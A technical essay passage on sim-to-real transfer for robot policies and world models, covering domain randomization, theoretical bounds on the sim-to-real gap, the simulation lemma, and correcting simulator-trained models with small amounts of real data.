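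Peng and colleagues also sent identical commands to the simulated and real arms, and the recorded movements differed significantly. The simulator therefore predicted the real arm's movements poorly, yet the policy trained in it, which could track the puck and correct its course, succeeded on that arm 89% of the time.

OpenAI then applied the method to a much harder problem, controlling a humanoid hand with 24 joints, in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The hand had to turn a block to one orientation after another, up to 50 times, without dropping it. The simulator varied friction by up to 30% either way, masses by up to 50% and the size of the block by up to 5%. It also imitated effects its physics engine left out, such as slack in the motors, and applied small random forces to the block.

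The trained policy managed a median of 50 turns in simulation and 13 on the real hand. When the team removed the physics randomization, the real median fell to 2, and with no randomization at all it was 0. A policy without memory had a real median of 3.5. Each figure comes from ten trials, and results varied widely, from 1 turn to 50 for the fully randomized policy. Randomization also increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from 3 years to about 100.

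### Widening the ranges automatically

OpenAI spent months tuning the ranges manually, but when Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 policy after modifying the robot hand, its average fell from 18.8 turns to 4.0. They presume that changes to the hand and the simulation caused the drop. Wear and repairs would alter most machines in a similar way, so ranges that covered a machine's real behavior last year may not cover it now.

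Their solution was automatic domain randomization, in which the training program sets the ranges. The program begins with a single simulator calibrated to the real hand, so every range has zero width. It then repeatedly picks one parameter, fixes it at the upper or lower end of its current range, draws the others at random and measures the policy's performance. If average performance over enough trials is above a threshold, the program moves that end of the range outward by a fixed step. If the average is below a second, lower threshold, it moves the end back inward. The ranges therefore grow only as fast as the policy learns to handle them.

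On the block-turning task, wider ranges produced much better results on the real hand:

| Ranges | Average turns in simulation | Average turns on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, extra large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, widest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy with hand-set ranges and the one with large automatic ranges, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. They did about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the policy with automatic ranges made five times as many turns. The two policies with the widest ranges also had more computing power, which may account for part of their advantage.

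The same method was used to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy carried out the moves. The hardest test was a sequence of 43 moves. When sensors in the cube measured the angles of its faces, the best policy completed the sequence in 2 of 10 trials and got at least halfway in 6. When the angles came from cameras instead, it never finished and got halfway in 2. This policy was trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

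By the end of training, the ranges included gravity from 6 to 14 m/s². No laboratory on Earth has gravity near either extreme, but a policy that can handle those extremes can probably handle many smaller errors too. This much variety is a drawback for a predictor, because a model trained on the full range has to infer the strength of gravity from each user's data before it can answer accurately, even though engineers already know it. A predictor's ranges should therefore reflect what people are unsure about.

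### What the network's memory contains

If these policies adapt by working out the physics, their memory should contain information about it. Andrychowicz and colleagues could correctly predict whether a simulated block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, using only the LSTM's internal state after five seconds of handling the block.

Akkaya and colleagues tested this more systematically by training a small separate network to predict, from the policy's memory, whether a given parameter was above or below its average. At the start of an episode, the network did no better than chance. Within several seconds, its accuracy was over 80% for the size of the cube but stayed between 50% and 60% for the Rubik's cube's mass. The block-turning policy stored more about mass. Akkaya and colleagues suggest this is because that policy tosses the block, so mass matters, whereas the Rubik's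 cube policy turns the cube slowly and carefully.

A parameter can be readable from the policy's memory without the policy using it, so interfering with the memory gives better evidence of use. In simulation, the hand's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took around 4 seconds. When the team wiped the memory partway through, flips slowed again and then recovered. They slowed in the same way when the team changed the physics and left the memory alone.

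A policy can also benefit from memory without identifying anything, as an example in Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, illustrates. A controller has to keep a number x near zero. At each step x changes according to

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t

where u_t is the controller's action and a is either 1.1 or −1.1, but the controller isn't told which. Suppose it has no memory and always sets u_t = k·x_t. Then x shrinks only if a + k is between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1, this requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1. For a = −1.1, it requires k to be between 0.1 and 2.1. No value of k satisfies both. But the rule u_t = −0.21·x_{t−1}, which uses the previous value of x, works in both cases, and x eventually shrinks by about 15% per step.

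This controller never determines whether a is positive or negative. A predictor would have to, because the next value of x depends on it. Two successive values of x and the action between them are enough to calculate a, apart from noise, but the controller's task doesn't require this calculation. A policy's successful adaptation is therefore weak evidence that its memory contains an accurate model of the physics.

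### How large the gap can be

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analysed mathematically how well a policy can perform without any real training data. They treat the simulator as a set of M Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the actions, the reward for each action and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The M processes differ only in those probabilities. One of them is the real environment, but the learner doesn't know which. An episode lasts H steps, and a policy can lose at most 1 unit of reward per step.

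The sim-to-real gap of a policy π is the reward it loses by not having been designed for the real environment:

Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real)

V^π is the expected total reward of π over an episode, and V* is the highest any policy could achieve. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the best average reward over all M processes, and they prove limits on that policy's gap in two situations.

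In the easier case, any two of the processes differ noticeably in the result of at least one action. The gap then grows no faster than log³(H), where H is the episode length, because a policy can try the actions that distinguish the processes, identify which one it is in, and act optimally from then on.

In the harder situation, some processes may be almost identical, and the policy may never find out which is real. The gap is then at most of the order of

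D × √( M³ H log(MH) )

which grows roughly as √H. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can avoid a gap of order √H in the worst case. Both limits grow more slowly than H, so the average loss per step approaches zero in a long episode. Only a policy with memory can achieve this in general, because one without memory can't use the results of its experiments.

D is the largest average number of steps needed to travel between any two states. The communicating assumption requires D to be finite, which means that every mistake can be undone. Without this assumption, the gap can be proportional to H, which is as bad as possible. For example, suppose one of two corridors ends in a pit from which a robot can't escape, and which corridor it is varies between simulators. The robot has no safe way to find out, and if it chooses wrong, it is stuck for the rest of the episode. A predictor would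 be in no danger and could correctly assign each corridor an equal chance of containing the pit, but its user would have no safe way to run the test that would improve the forecast.

The bounds are more useful for explaining why randomization can work than for predicting how well it will work. With 100 candidate simulators, and with D, the logarithm and any unstated constant set to 1, the second bound is lower than the maximum possible loss only for episodes of more than a million steps. At the robot hand's rate of about 12 actions per second, a million steps would take about 23 hours of continuous work.

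The limit is even larger for continuous ranges, because it is divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to reality. If "close" means within the right tenth of the range for each of ten parameters, that probability is one in ten billion. Peng and colleagues succeeded with 95 parameters, presumably because many have little effect on pushing a puck.

The assumption that training finds the best policy is also a strong one. Fujinami and colleagues prove that a standard training method finds the best controller for a class of simple linear systems, but only if the randomized systems are sufficiently similar to each other. Randomizing over a wider range makes that similarity less likely, though it also makes the set more likely to include the real system. All of Chen and colleagues' bounds apply only if the set includes the real system.

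### Fitting the ranges to real data

Uniform ranges ignore any recordings that engineers already have of the real system. Offline domain randomization uses those recordings to decide which simulators to draw. In the version that Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse, the parameters follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean m and covariance C, which describes its spread. Given N recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, the method chooses m and C to maximize

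Σ_i log E_{ξ ~ N(m, C)} [ P_ξ(s′_i | s_i, a_i) ]

It favours simulators that would have made the recorded outcomes likely. Training then proceeds as before, with simulator parameters drawn from the fitted distribution.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that as the recordings accumulate, the mean converges to the real parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. The proof requires that some setting of the simulator matches reality, that the predictions change smoothly with the parameters, and that no other distribution would explain the data equally well. Randomization matters while data are scarce, but with enough informative data the method becomes system identification, the estimation of a real system's unknown parameters. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. It concerns the accuracy of the simulator itself, so it bears more directly on prediction than most results about policies.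 The paper also tightens the first of Chen and colleagues' limits from log³(H) to log(H).

The warehouse operators' log shows how much a simulator can add to poor data. A neural network could learn nothing from ten million pushes that all ended near the one-metre mark, but a simulator with the friction formula built in needs only one of them. A push at 2.0 m/s that ends after 1.02 m implies μ = 0.2. With that value, the formula correctly predicts that a push at 2.8 m/s on the same floor will move the block 2.0 m. The engineers' knowledge of physics makes up for the missing fast push. If their formula were wrong, the method would still select the value of μ that best fitted the log, and the forecast for the fast push could be badly off.

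Some parameters can't be recovered from a given log, however long it is. For example, the mass of the block cancels out of the friction formula, so records of speeds and distances contain no information about it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in such cases the estimate approaches the set of distributions that fit the data equally well. Not knowing the mass doesn't make forecasts of distance worse, but a model fitted to this log would have no basis for saying how much force it takes to get the block up to 2.8 m/s, because that depends on the mass.

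### Which causes randomization teaches

A system that performs well across enough different environments must have learned something about cause and effect. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) made this idea precise. Its setting is a network of variables that influence one another. An agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a reward. Interventions can change the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant.

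The central idea of the proof is to infer probabilities from the points at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a block will pass the one-metre mark after a fast push, and an experimenter wants to use these bets to find q, the true probability that the block passes if left alone. She announces that she will catch the block before the mark with probability p and otherwise leave it alone. The block now passes with probability (1 − p)q, so the agent should bet on it passing as long as this is more than one half. If the agent switches its bet when p reaches 0.375, then 0.625 × q = 0.5, so q must be 0.8.

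Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of such interventions, one can recover from its choices the full causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that directly or indirectly influence its reward. If its choices are only nearly optimal (it has a small regret), the recovered probabilities are approximate, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, and weak causal links may be missed. The result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions are those in which effects cancel exactly.

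The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the reward by changing the environment, such as bets, classifications and forecasts. This excludes the robot hand, whose actions move the block, but includes a predictor whose answers don't influence what it predicts. If such a predictor stays accurate under a sufficiently wide range of interventions, it must have learned an approximate causal model.

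Domain randomization supplies some of those interventions. When a program sets the friction at random, independently of everything else, it breaks any link between friction and the choice of push. But the theorem requires good performance under interventions on every relevant variable, including intermediate ones such as the block's speed halfway through a slide. Randomization normally changes only the settings at the start of an episode. Training also optimizes the average over all draws, so a network can do badly on rare combinations of parameters with little effect on that average. Engineers can partly address both problems by editing the simulator's state partway through an episode and testing the worst cases separately.

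What a network learns about a randomized variable also depends on its training objective. Object colours varied in Tobin and colleagues' simulator but had no effect on the right answer, so the best strategy was to ignore them. In the robot hand experiments, the mass of the Rubik's cube varied and affected how the cube moved, but it made little difference to the reward, and little information about it appeared in the policy's memory. A world model has to predict the movement itself, so its objective should make it learn about mass whenever mass visibly changes what happens. This is a reason to train the predictor on its own loss rather than extract it from a policy. The robot hand experiments examined only policies, so they don't test whether a world model would store more.

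If a variable never changes in training, the network can absorb its value into everything else it learns. Fixing gravity at 9.8 m/s² is harmless for a model used in a warehouse, but that model couldn't be trusted to predict what happens on the Moon. Andrychowicz and colleagues may have run into the same problem when they gave their robot hand a ball instead of a block. The hand rarely managed more than a few turns in a row, and one of their explanations is that they had not randomized any of the parameters that govern rolling.

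Some causes are missing from the simulator. The real hand sometimes got stuck because an edge of the object caught in a screw hole. The simulated hand had no screw holes, so the network could not have learned about them under any choice of randomization ranges.

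## Where simulators and reality differ, and how the error grows

Roboticists have known since at least the early 1990s that a controller can come to depend on a simulator's mistakes. Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like walking robots at MIT, warned in *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992) that programs that work in simulation are likely to fail on real robots, because real sensors and motors behave differently. He also warned that researchers who never check their work on a real robot may spend their time on problems that don't exist outside the simulation.

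Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey tested the first warning in *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995). They evolved controllers in simulation for a small two-wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles or approach a light, and varied the amount of simulated noise. The real robot behaved very much like the simulated one when the noise was realistic, and less so when it wasn't. Both works study controllers, which are policies. A predictor has the same problem more directly, because its forecasts are only as good as the simulator it learned from.

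### Four places where a simulator can be wrong

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between simulators and reality into observation (what the agent sees), action (what its commands do), transition (what happens next) and reward (how the result is scored). The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest catalogue of the physical causes.

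An observation gap is a difference between simulated and real sensor readings. Fast simulators often render images as if through an ideal pinhole camera, which omits lens flare and the skew of moving objects in cameras that record an image row by row. Real depth sensors lose data at the edges of objects. Engineers usually draw simulated sensor noise from a bell curve of fixed width, but real noise varies with temperature, motion and the surface in view. If a predictor's estimate of a block's starting position is off by three centimetres, its forecast of the final position will be off by three centimetres even with perfect physics.

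An action gap exists when a command doesn't produce the intended motion. In most simulators, a motor delivers the requested torque instantly. Real motors lag and gears have slack, and the manufacturer's firmware may filter or cap commands in ways that outsiders can't inspect. With an unmodelled delay of 50 milliseconds, a pusher moving at 2 m/s travels an extra 10 cm before it responds to a stop command. The gap also means that a correct prediction may not match what happens. If a user asks how far a block will slide after a push at 2.8 m/s, but the machine delivers 2.6 m/s, the block will slide 14% less far than the correct prediction for 2.8 m/s.

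The transition gap concerns what happens after an action takes effect, and contact between objects is one of its main causes. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. To save computing time, most simulators use rigid bodies that touch at a few points. A robot trained on rigid boxes may grip a soft parcel in the wrong place and drop it. Batteries, wear and heat also change how a machine moves, but simulators rarely include them. People are even harder to simulate, and simulated people usually follow preset paths with a few basic reactions.

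Even a simulator with the right physical laws and parameters can be wrong, because it advances time in steps. Suppose a block starts at 2 m/s on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, where it should stop after 0.68 m. The simplest method assumes that the block's speed stays constant during each step. With steps of a tenth of a second, it gives a stopping distance of 0.78 m. Steps of a hundredth of a second reduce the error to about a centimetre but take ten times as much computation.

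A reward gap is a bad definition of success. The warehouse simulator might count any push that leaves a block within 5 cm of the mark as a success, even if the same push would break the contents of a real box. Aljalbout and colleagues add that simulated rewards often use information no real robot has, such as an exact record of every collision. A bad reward affects a predictor's physics indirectly, by influencing which actions the agent practises. If gentle pushes earn no extra reward, the agent will produce little data about them.

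Liu and colleagues apply the same division to language models that use software tools. They cite tests of how well models use the tools, rather than how well they predict what the tools would do. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% when users wrote in English to 28.5% when they wrote in Chinese, and the rate for the open model Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often picked the right tool but copied Chinese text into fields where the software needed English. Tests with English-speaking users would have missed this failure.

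### Measuring the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, a difference between two environments, from the performance gap, a difference between one policy's scores in them. For the physics, the definitions are roughly

reality gap = average over real states and actions of D( simulated next state, real next state )

performance gap = | policy's score in simulation − policy's score in reality |

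where D is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The performance gap can be small when the reality gap is large, as it was for Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing policy. A useless policy that scores zero in both places has no performance gap at all.

Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that robot builders should aim for a small performance gap, since an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. That is sensible for anyone deploying a policy, but when only the predictor is deployed, there is no policy to compensate for errors in the simulated physics, so the reality gap matters instead.

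The most direct test for a predictor is replay error. Engineers record a real robot's actions and the states that followed, feed the same actions to the simulator without letting it correct itself, and average the squared distance between the simulated and real states:

replay error = (1/T) × Σ_t ‖ simulated state_t − real state_t ‖²

A high replay error is strong evidence of a large reality gap, but a low one suggests a small gap only for actions like those in the recording. For example, a model that always predicts "one metre" has a replay error of almost zero on the warehouse operators' log.

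Another common measure is the correlation between simulated and real scores across many policies. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation and 50%, 40% and 30% in reality, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every forecast is 40 points too high. *ProWorld*'s 0.95 is a correlation of this kind, which is good evidence that a model can rank policies but weaker evidence that any single forecast is accurate.

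### How small errors add up

The standard result on how errors accumulate is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on efficient exploration. It bounds how much the total reward a given policy earns in a simulator can differ from what it would earn in reality.

The lemma measures the simulator's error at each step by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two forecasts in the probability they give to any event. If the distance is ε = 0.001, the simulator is never wrong by more than a tenth of a percentage point about anything that could happen on the next step. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the simulator gets them right, and that each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. The argument, which *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets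 out in more technical form, has four steps:

1. Find the most that any policy can earn. This is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points when γ = 0.99.
2. Take the first step in reality and all the others in the simulator. The next state's probabilities change by at most ε, and whatever follows is worth between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The policy's estimated value therefore changes by at most γε/(1 − γ), or 0.099 points when ε = 0.001.
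3. Take the second step in reality too, then the third, and so on. Each switch can change the estimate by at most γ times as much as the previous one.
4. Add up all the changes. The total is at most γε/(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …).

The result is

| real value − simulated value | ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. It appears twice because every step is another chance for an error, and a single error can affect every later reward. Looking twice as far ahead therefore makes the possible total error about four times as large.

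With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the simulated value is within 9.9 points of the real one, on a scale of 100. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 99 points, so a simulator can be 99% right about every step without giving a useful guarantee about the real value.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that this is too pessimistic. The usual proof keeps adding new errors even after the simulated and real histories have nothing left in common. They track the overlap between the two instead, at least a fraction 1 − ε of which survives each step, and arrive at

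| real value − simulated value | ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

This gives 9.0 points for ε = 0.001 and 49.7 for ε = 0.01. No better limit is possible without further assumptions, because some systems reach it. One example is a machine that earns one point per step until it breaks down for good, with a 1% chance of breaking at each step. A simulator that leaves out breakdowns would predict single steps correctly 99% of the time, but it would give the machine a value of 100 points when the real value is about 50.

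Recorded data may not reveal such a fault either. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that the rare failures that matter most for safety may never appear in a fixed training set.

The overlap argument also applies directly to a predictor. When a user asks about the state of a system after t steps, the probability the model gives to any event can be off by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^t:

| Steps ahead | Largest error, ε = 0.001 | Largest error, ε = 0.01 |
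|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| 10 | 1.0 points | 9.6 points |
| 100 | 9.5 points | 63 points |
| 1,000 | 63 points | nearly 100 points |

(The errors are in percentage points of probability.)

These are worst cases, and errors often cancel or fade. The lemma also fits some simulators badly. If a simulator predicts with certainty that a block will stop at 1.33 m, and the block always stops at 1.34 m, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, even though a one-centimetre error would matter in few warehouses.

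For such cases, it makes more sense to measure the error as a distance. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by some factor and adds 1 mm. If the factor is 0.9, the total never exceeds 1 cm. If it is 1.1, the total is more than a metre after 50 steps. Friction limits the error for a sliding block by bringing it to rest. But Aljalbout and colleagues class turbulent air among the chaotic phenomena that even a perfect model couldn't reproduce, because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow so quickly.

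### Why a planner does worse than a forecaster

The simulation lemma applies to a policy chosen in advance. Lobel and Parr show that the loss in reward can double when a planner uses the model to choose the policy. The model may overrate the chosen policy by as much as the lemma's error bound and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so the planner can fall short of the best achievable reward by twice the bound.

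Choosing actions by their forecasts also favours those the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 different pushes would each move a block exactly one metre, and a model's forecasts have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The forecast for any one push will be off by about 8 cm on average, and is as likely to be too high as too low. A planner searching for the longest slide will compare all 1,000 and pick the one with the highest forecast, which will be about 1.32 m. The model's errors are the same typical size as before, but the planner has picked the largest overestimate. With a million pushes, the highest forecast would be about 1.49 m.

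Planners also tend to leave the region where the model has data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma, which uses the model's error on its training data rather than its worst error anywhere. This is more realistic, but it adds a term to the limit for how far the new policy departs from the one that gathered the data. This term can be large when a planner finds a strange new plan. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, which learned to stop the model's monsters from firing, is an extreme case.

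A planner has the advantage of being able to observe the result of each action and plan again. It can also get by with a model that is accurate in only a few situations. Aljalbout and colleagues cite research in which models focused on high-reward situations led to better control than models meant to be equally accurate everywhere. This result is a concern for developers who plan to release only the predictor, because their users will also ask what happens when things go badly, and a model tuned for control may be least accurate in those cases.

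### Wrong parameters and missing mechanisms

Some simulators use the correct physical laws but have the wrong parameter values. These are the errors that domain randomization and system identification can fix. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a recorded push that could be explained by either a heavy block or a rough table. Even when the recording can't show which explanation is correct, both often give the same forecast for the next push.

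A missing mechanism is a more serious problem. Suppose a thin film of oil covers the warehouse floor, so that the drag on a block is proportional to its speed. The block then slows according to

dv/dt = −k·v

and covers a total distance of v/k, where v is its starting speed. The engineers don't know about the oil. Their simulator contains only dry friction, for which the distance is v²/(2μg).

They make one test push at 2 m/s, and the block stops after 0.68 m. The friction formula gives μ ≈ 0.30, an ordinary value that nobody would question. For a push at 4 m/s, the friction model predicts 2.72 m, because in that model doubling the speed quadruples the distance. On the oily floor, doubling the speed only doubles the distance, so the block stops after 1.36 m.

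| Starting speed | Real distance | Prediction with μ = 0.30 | μ that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.34 m | 0.17 m | 0.15 |
| 2 m/s | 0.68 m | 0.68 m | 0.30 |
| 4 m/s | 1.36 m | 2.72 m | 0.60 |

A wider friction range doesn't help, because no single value of μ fits more than one row. If the engineers had randomized μ from 0.1 to 0.6, the model's forecast for the fast push would have included 1.36 m before the test push but excluded it afterwards. Repeating the test at 2 m/s would make the model more confident of the wrong answer, since each repetition would agree with μ = 0.30. The guarantees for domain randomization don't apply, because they assume that one of the simulators matches reality.

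A second test at 4 m/s would show that something is wrong, but not what the model should predict next. At 3 m/s the block actually travels 1.02 m, while the model would predict 1.53 m with μ = 0.30 and 0.77 m with μ = 0.60. A network trained only on dry floors has no pair of pushes like these in its training data, so its training doesn't determine how it will combine them.

Engineers can partly allow for mechanisms they haven't thought of by adding small random forces to the simulation, as OpenAI did for its robot hand. This can help a policy, which only has to detect that the block is off course and correct it. In a predictor, the same noise widens the forecast. The wider forecast reflects the uncertainty better than a precise 2.72 m does, but its centre is still in the wrong place.

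### What acting in a simulator can discover

As the oil film example shows, an agent acting in a simulator can in general discover the consequences of the laws programmed into the simulator, but not laws that were left out. Suppose the real floor has either dry friction or oily drag. The simulator's code is the same in both cases, so a simulated push has the same result. However many pushes the agent simulates, the odds of the two hypotheses don't change, and a cleverer agent or a better exploration bonus wouldn't help. One more real push, at a different speed, would show which hypothesis is true.

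An obvious objection is that simulated experience has produced much new knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero discovered strategies in chess and Go that were new to human players and changed how people play (Silver and Sutton, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025). Its successor in mathematics, AlphaProof, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

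These were real discoveries, but they stayed within the limit. The rules of chess fit on a page and imply which openings are strong, yet people had not worked this out in centuries of play. There was also no sim-to-real gap, because a simulated game of chess is a real game of chess. Both examples come from systems that act, though a predictor could make the same kind of discovery, such as forecasting who will win from a position nobody has reached.

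Astronomy provides a physical test of the same idea. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws to calculate that an unseen planet could be disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of the position he predicted. He later used the same approach to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and predicted a planet that doesn't exist. The oddity came from an error in Newton's laws themselves, and remained unexplained until Einstein's general relativity. Calculations helped expose that error, but only because astronomers could compare them with real measurements of Mercury.

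The limit is less strict than it sounds, because a law missing at one level may follow from laws at a lower level. A simulator doesn't need a drag formula if it models the oil as a fluid, since the drag then emerges from the flow. In principle it could model the oil's molecules, but a film a tenth of a millimetre thick under a block 10 cm square contains around 10²¹ of them, far too many to simulate. Engineers therefore have to take shortcuts, and each one leaves out some effects that basic physics would have included. Most of what robot simulators lack is of this kind. Known physics explains why a parcel crumples, for example. If a simulator leaves crumpling out, its engineers either judged that it would take too much computation to model or didn't think of it.

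This makes simulators most promising where the basic rules are known and take little compute to apply, but their consequences are hard to foresee. Formal mathematics, software and much of engineering are like this. Simulators are least promising for questions about people, new materials or living things, where nobody could write down the rules in enough detail.

### The case for learning from reality

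Silver and Sutton believe that AI needs real experience for much the same reason. They suggest that an AI trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on ideas from 300 years ago might use Newtonian mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and comparing the results with their expectations. In their view, a system that can't do this will only repeat what people already believe. They are writing about human data, but the same point applies to a simulator, which also records what its builders believe.

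They also criticize simulation itself, arguing that the agents that mastered board games and video games never progressed from closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of reality. This is too strong as a claim about robots, because Aljalbout and colleagues list successful transfers from simulation in walking, grasping and drone racing, including drones that beat human champions. But each of those policies does one kind of task with a well-defined goal, so the criticism still applies to general-purpose agents.

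Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton make a broader argument in *The Big World Hypothesis* (2024). According to the summary of a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation needs continual updating. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’* quotes Sutton as saying, "The world is infinitely complex, and any simulation of it is like, microscopic."

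The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, makes a related argument in *Embedded World-Models* (2018). An agent is part of the world it models, so an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself.

These arguments rule out a perfect simulator, but most users don't need one. The friction formula ignores nearly everything about a warehouse and still predicts to within a few centimetres where a block will stop on a dry floor. A simulator is good enough if its omissions don't affect the answer to the question at hand, and that can be true however large the world is. Researchers who take the big-world view still want simulators for their own experiments. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, propose two criteria for environments that would capture the difficulty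 of learning in a vast world but be small enough for quick tests.

The stronger part of the argument is that reality changes. A simulator that is accurate today will become less accurate as motors wear, floors get oily and people change their habits. So will a predictor that stops learning at release, however well it was trained.

Silver and Sutton's answer is an agent that acts in the real world throughout its life and keeps correcting its world model. This is the opposite of confined agency. It is also hard to do in practice. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) notes that actions in a real system have real consequences, so safety and expense restrict what a learner may try, sometimes so much that it can only watch. But in Silver and Sutton's own examples from the history of science, people run the experiments. They make a good case that a predictor needs fresh data from reality,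 but a much weaker one that an autonomous AI has to collect it.

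## Correcting the model with real data, and who acts to collect it

A world model trained in a simulator needs some data from reality, and someone or something has to act to collect it. If the learning system does this in pursuit of a goal, its agency is no longer confined to the simulator, even if developers delete the policy before release. Recent robot experiments suggest that a small amount of real data can be enough, often less than an hour's worth, and that the learning system doesn't always have to collect it. Most of these experiments measure how well a robot performs after the correction, and only a few measure prediction accuracy.

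### Training everything in simulation and updating one part

Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, present SimDist, a method that builds a complete planning system in simulation and then updates only one part of it on a real robot:

1. Train an expert policy in the simulator by reinforcement learning, with access to the simulator's exact state. Save copies of the policy from earlier in its training, along with its value function, which estimates the total future reward from any state.
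2. Generate data with the expert and the partly trained copies, adding random noise to their actions for short stretches.
3. Train a world model on this data, using only what the real robot's sensors would show.
4. Let the robot act. A planner samples hundreds of action sequences, predicts the result of each, and scores it by the predicted rewards plus the value of the final state.
5. Update the dynamics model on the record of what happened, and return to step 4.

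The system trained in step 3 contains an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward model, a value model and a small policy that suggests actions to the planner. Training minimizes the sum

L_sim = dynamics error + c₁ × reward error + c₂ × value error + c₃ × imitation error

where the constants balance the terms. The dynamics error is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder computes from the next observation. In step 5, Levy and colleagues freeze everything except the dynamics model and keep only the first term, so the correction requires a record of actions and observations but no rewards.

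They tested SimDist on four tasks. A robot arm had to insert a square peg into a hole or screw a leg into a table. A four-legged robot had to cross a Teflon-covered slope with slippery plastic on its feet, or cross memory foam, whose give the simulator did not model. On the two walking tasks, they compared SimDist with IQL and RLPD, two reinforcement-learning methods that adjust the policy directly, and gave all three the same amount of real data:

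| Task and real data | SimDist before real data | SimDist after | IQL after | RLPD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery slope, 35.7 minutes | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Foam, 32.1 minutes | 5 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 | not tested |

RLPD made the robot unstable during training on the foam, so there was no final test. On the arm tasks, the comparison also included Diffusion Policy and π0.5, which imitated 100 human demonstrations. Levy and colleagues report that SimDist needs roughly 15 to 30 minutes of real data and typically scored about twice as high as any of the other methods.

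The variety of the simulated data mattered a great deal. In a separate set of tests, run entirely in simulation, the team retrained the system on different datasets and measured its success rate:

| Simulated training data | Peg insertion | Table leg |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixed dataset | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Half of it | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| A tenth of it | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Expert data only, same amount as the full dataset | 0.10 | 0.05 |

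For the arm, training on expert data alone was nearly as bad as training on a tenth of the full dataset. Only about 36% of the actions in the full dataset were optimal, and the rest provided examples of mistakes and recoveries. A planner has to recognize bad action sequences to reject them, and expert data contains few. The warehouse operators' log had the same problem. The walking robot was less affected, losing about a quarter of its reward when trained on expert data alone. These figures measure how well the whole system acts, so they don't separate the damage to the dynamics model from the damage to the reward and value models.

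### The part a predictor would keep

Levy and colleagues also tested the model's predictions on a real crossing of the slippery slope that was not in its training data. Updating the model with real data reduced its average dynamics loss on this crossing from 0.076 to 0.019. The loss values have no physical meaning, but the team also converted the predictions into positions of the robot's front left foot. The original model predicted that the foot would grip, while the updated one correctly predicted that it would slip. This is direct evidence of better forecasts, although it comes from a single crossing on which the robot's own planner chose the actions.

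The encoder, reward model and value model worked on the real robot without any change. The reward and value models only have to rank states, and a peg that is closer to the hole and better aligned is a better state both in the simulator and in reality. When the team also trained the value model on the real data, performance collapsed. Only the dynamics model needed real data, because it predicts the results of actions, and those results differed on the slippery slope.

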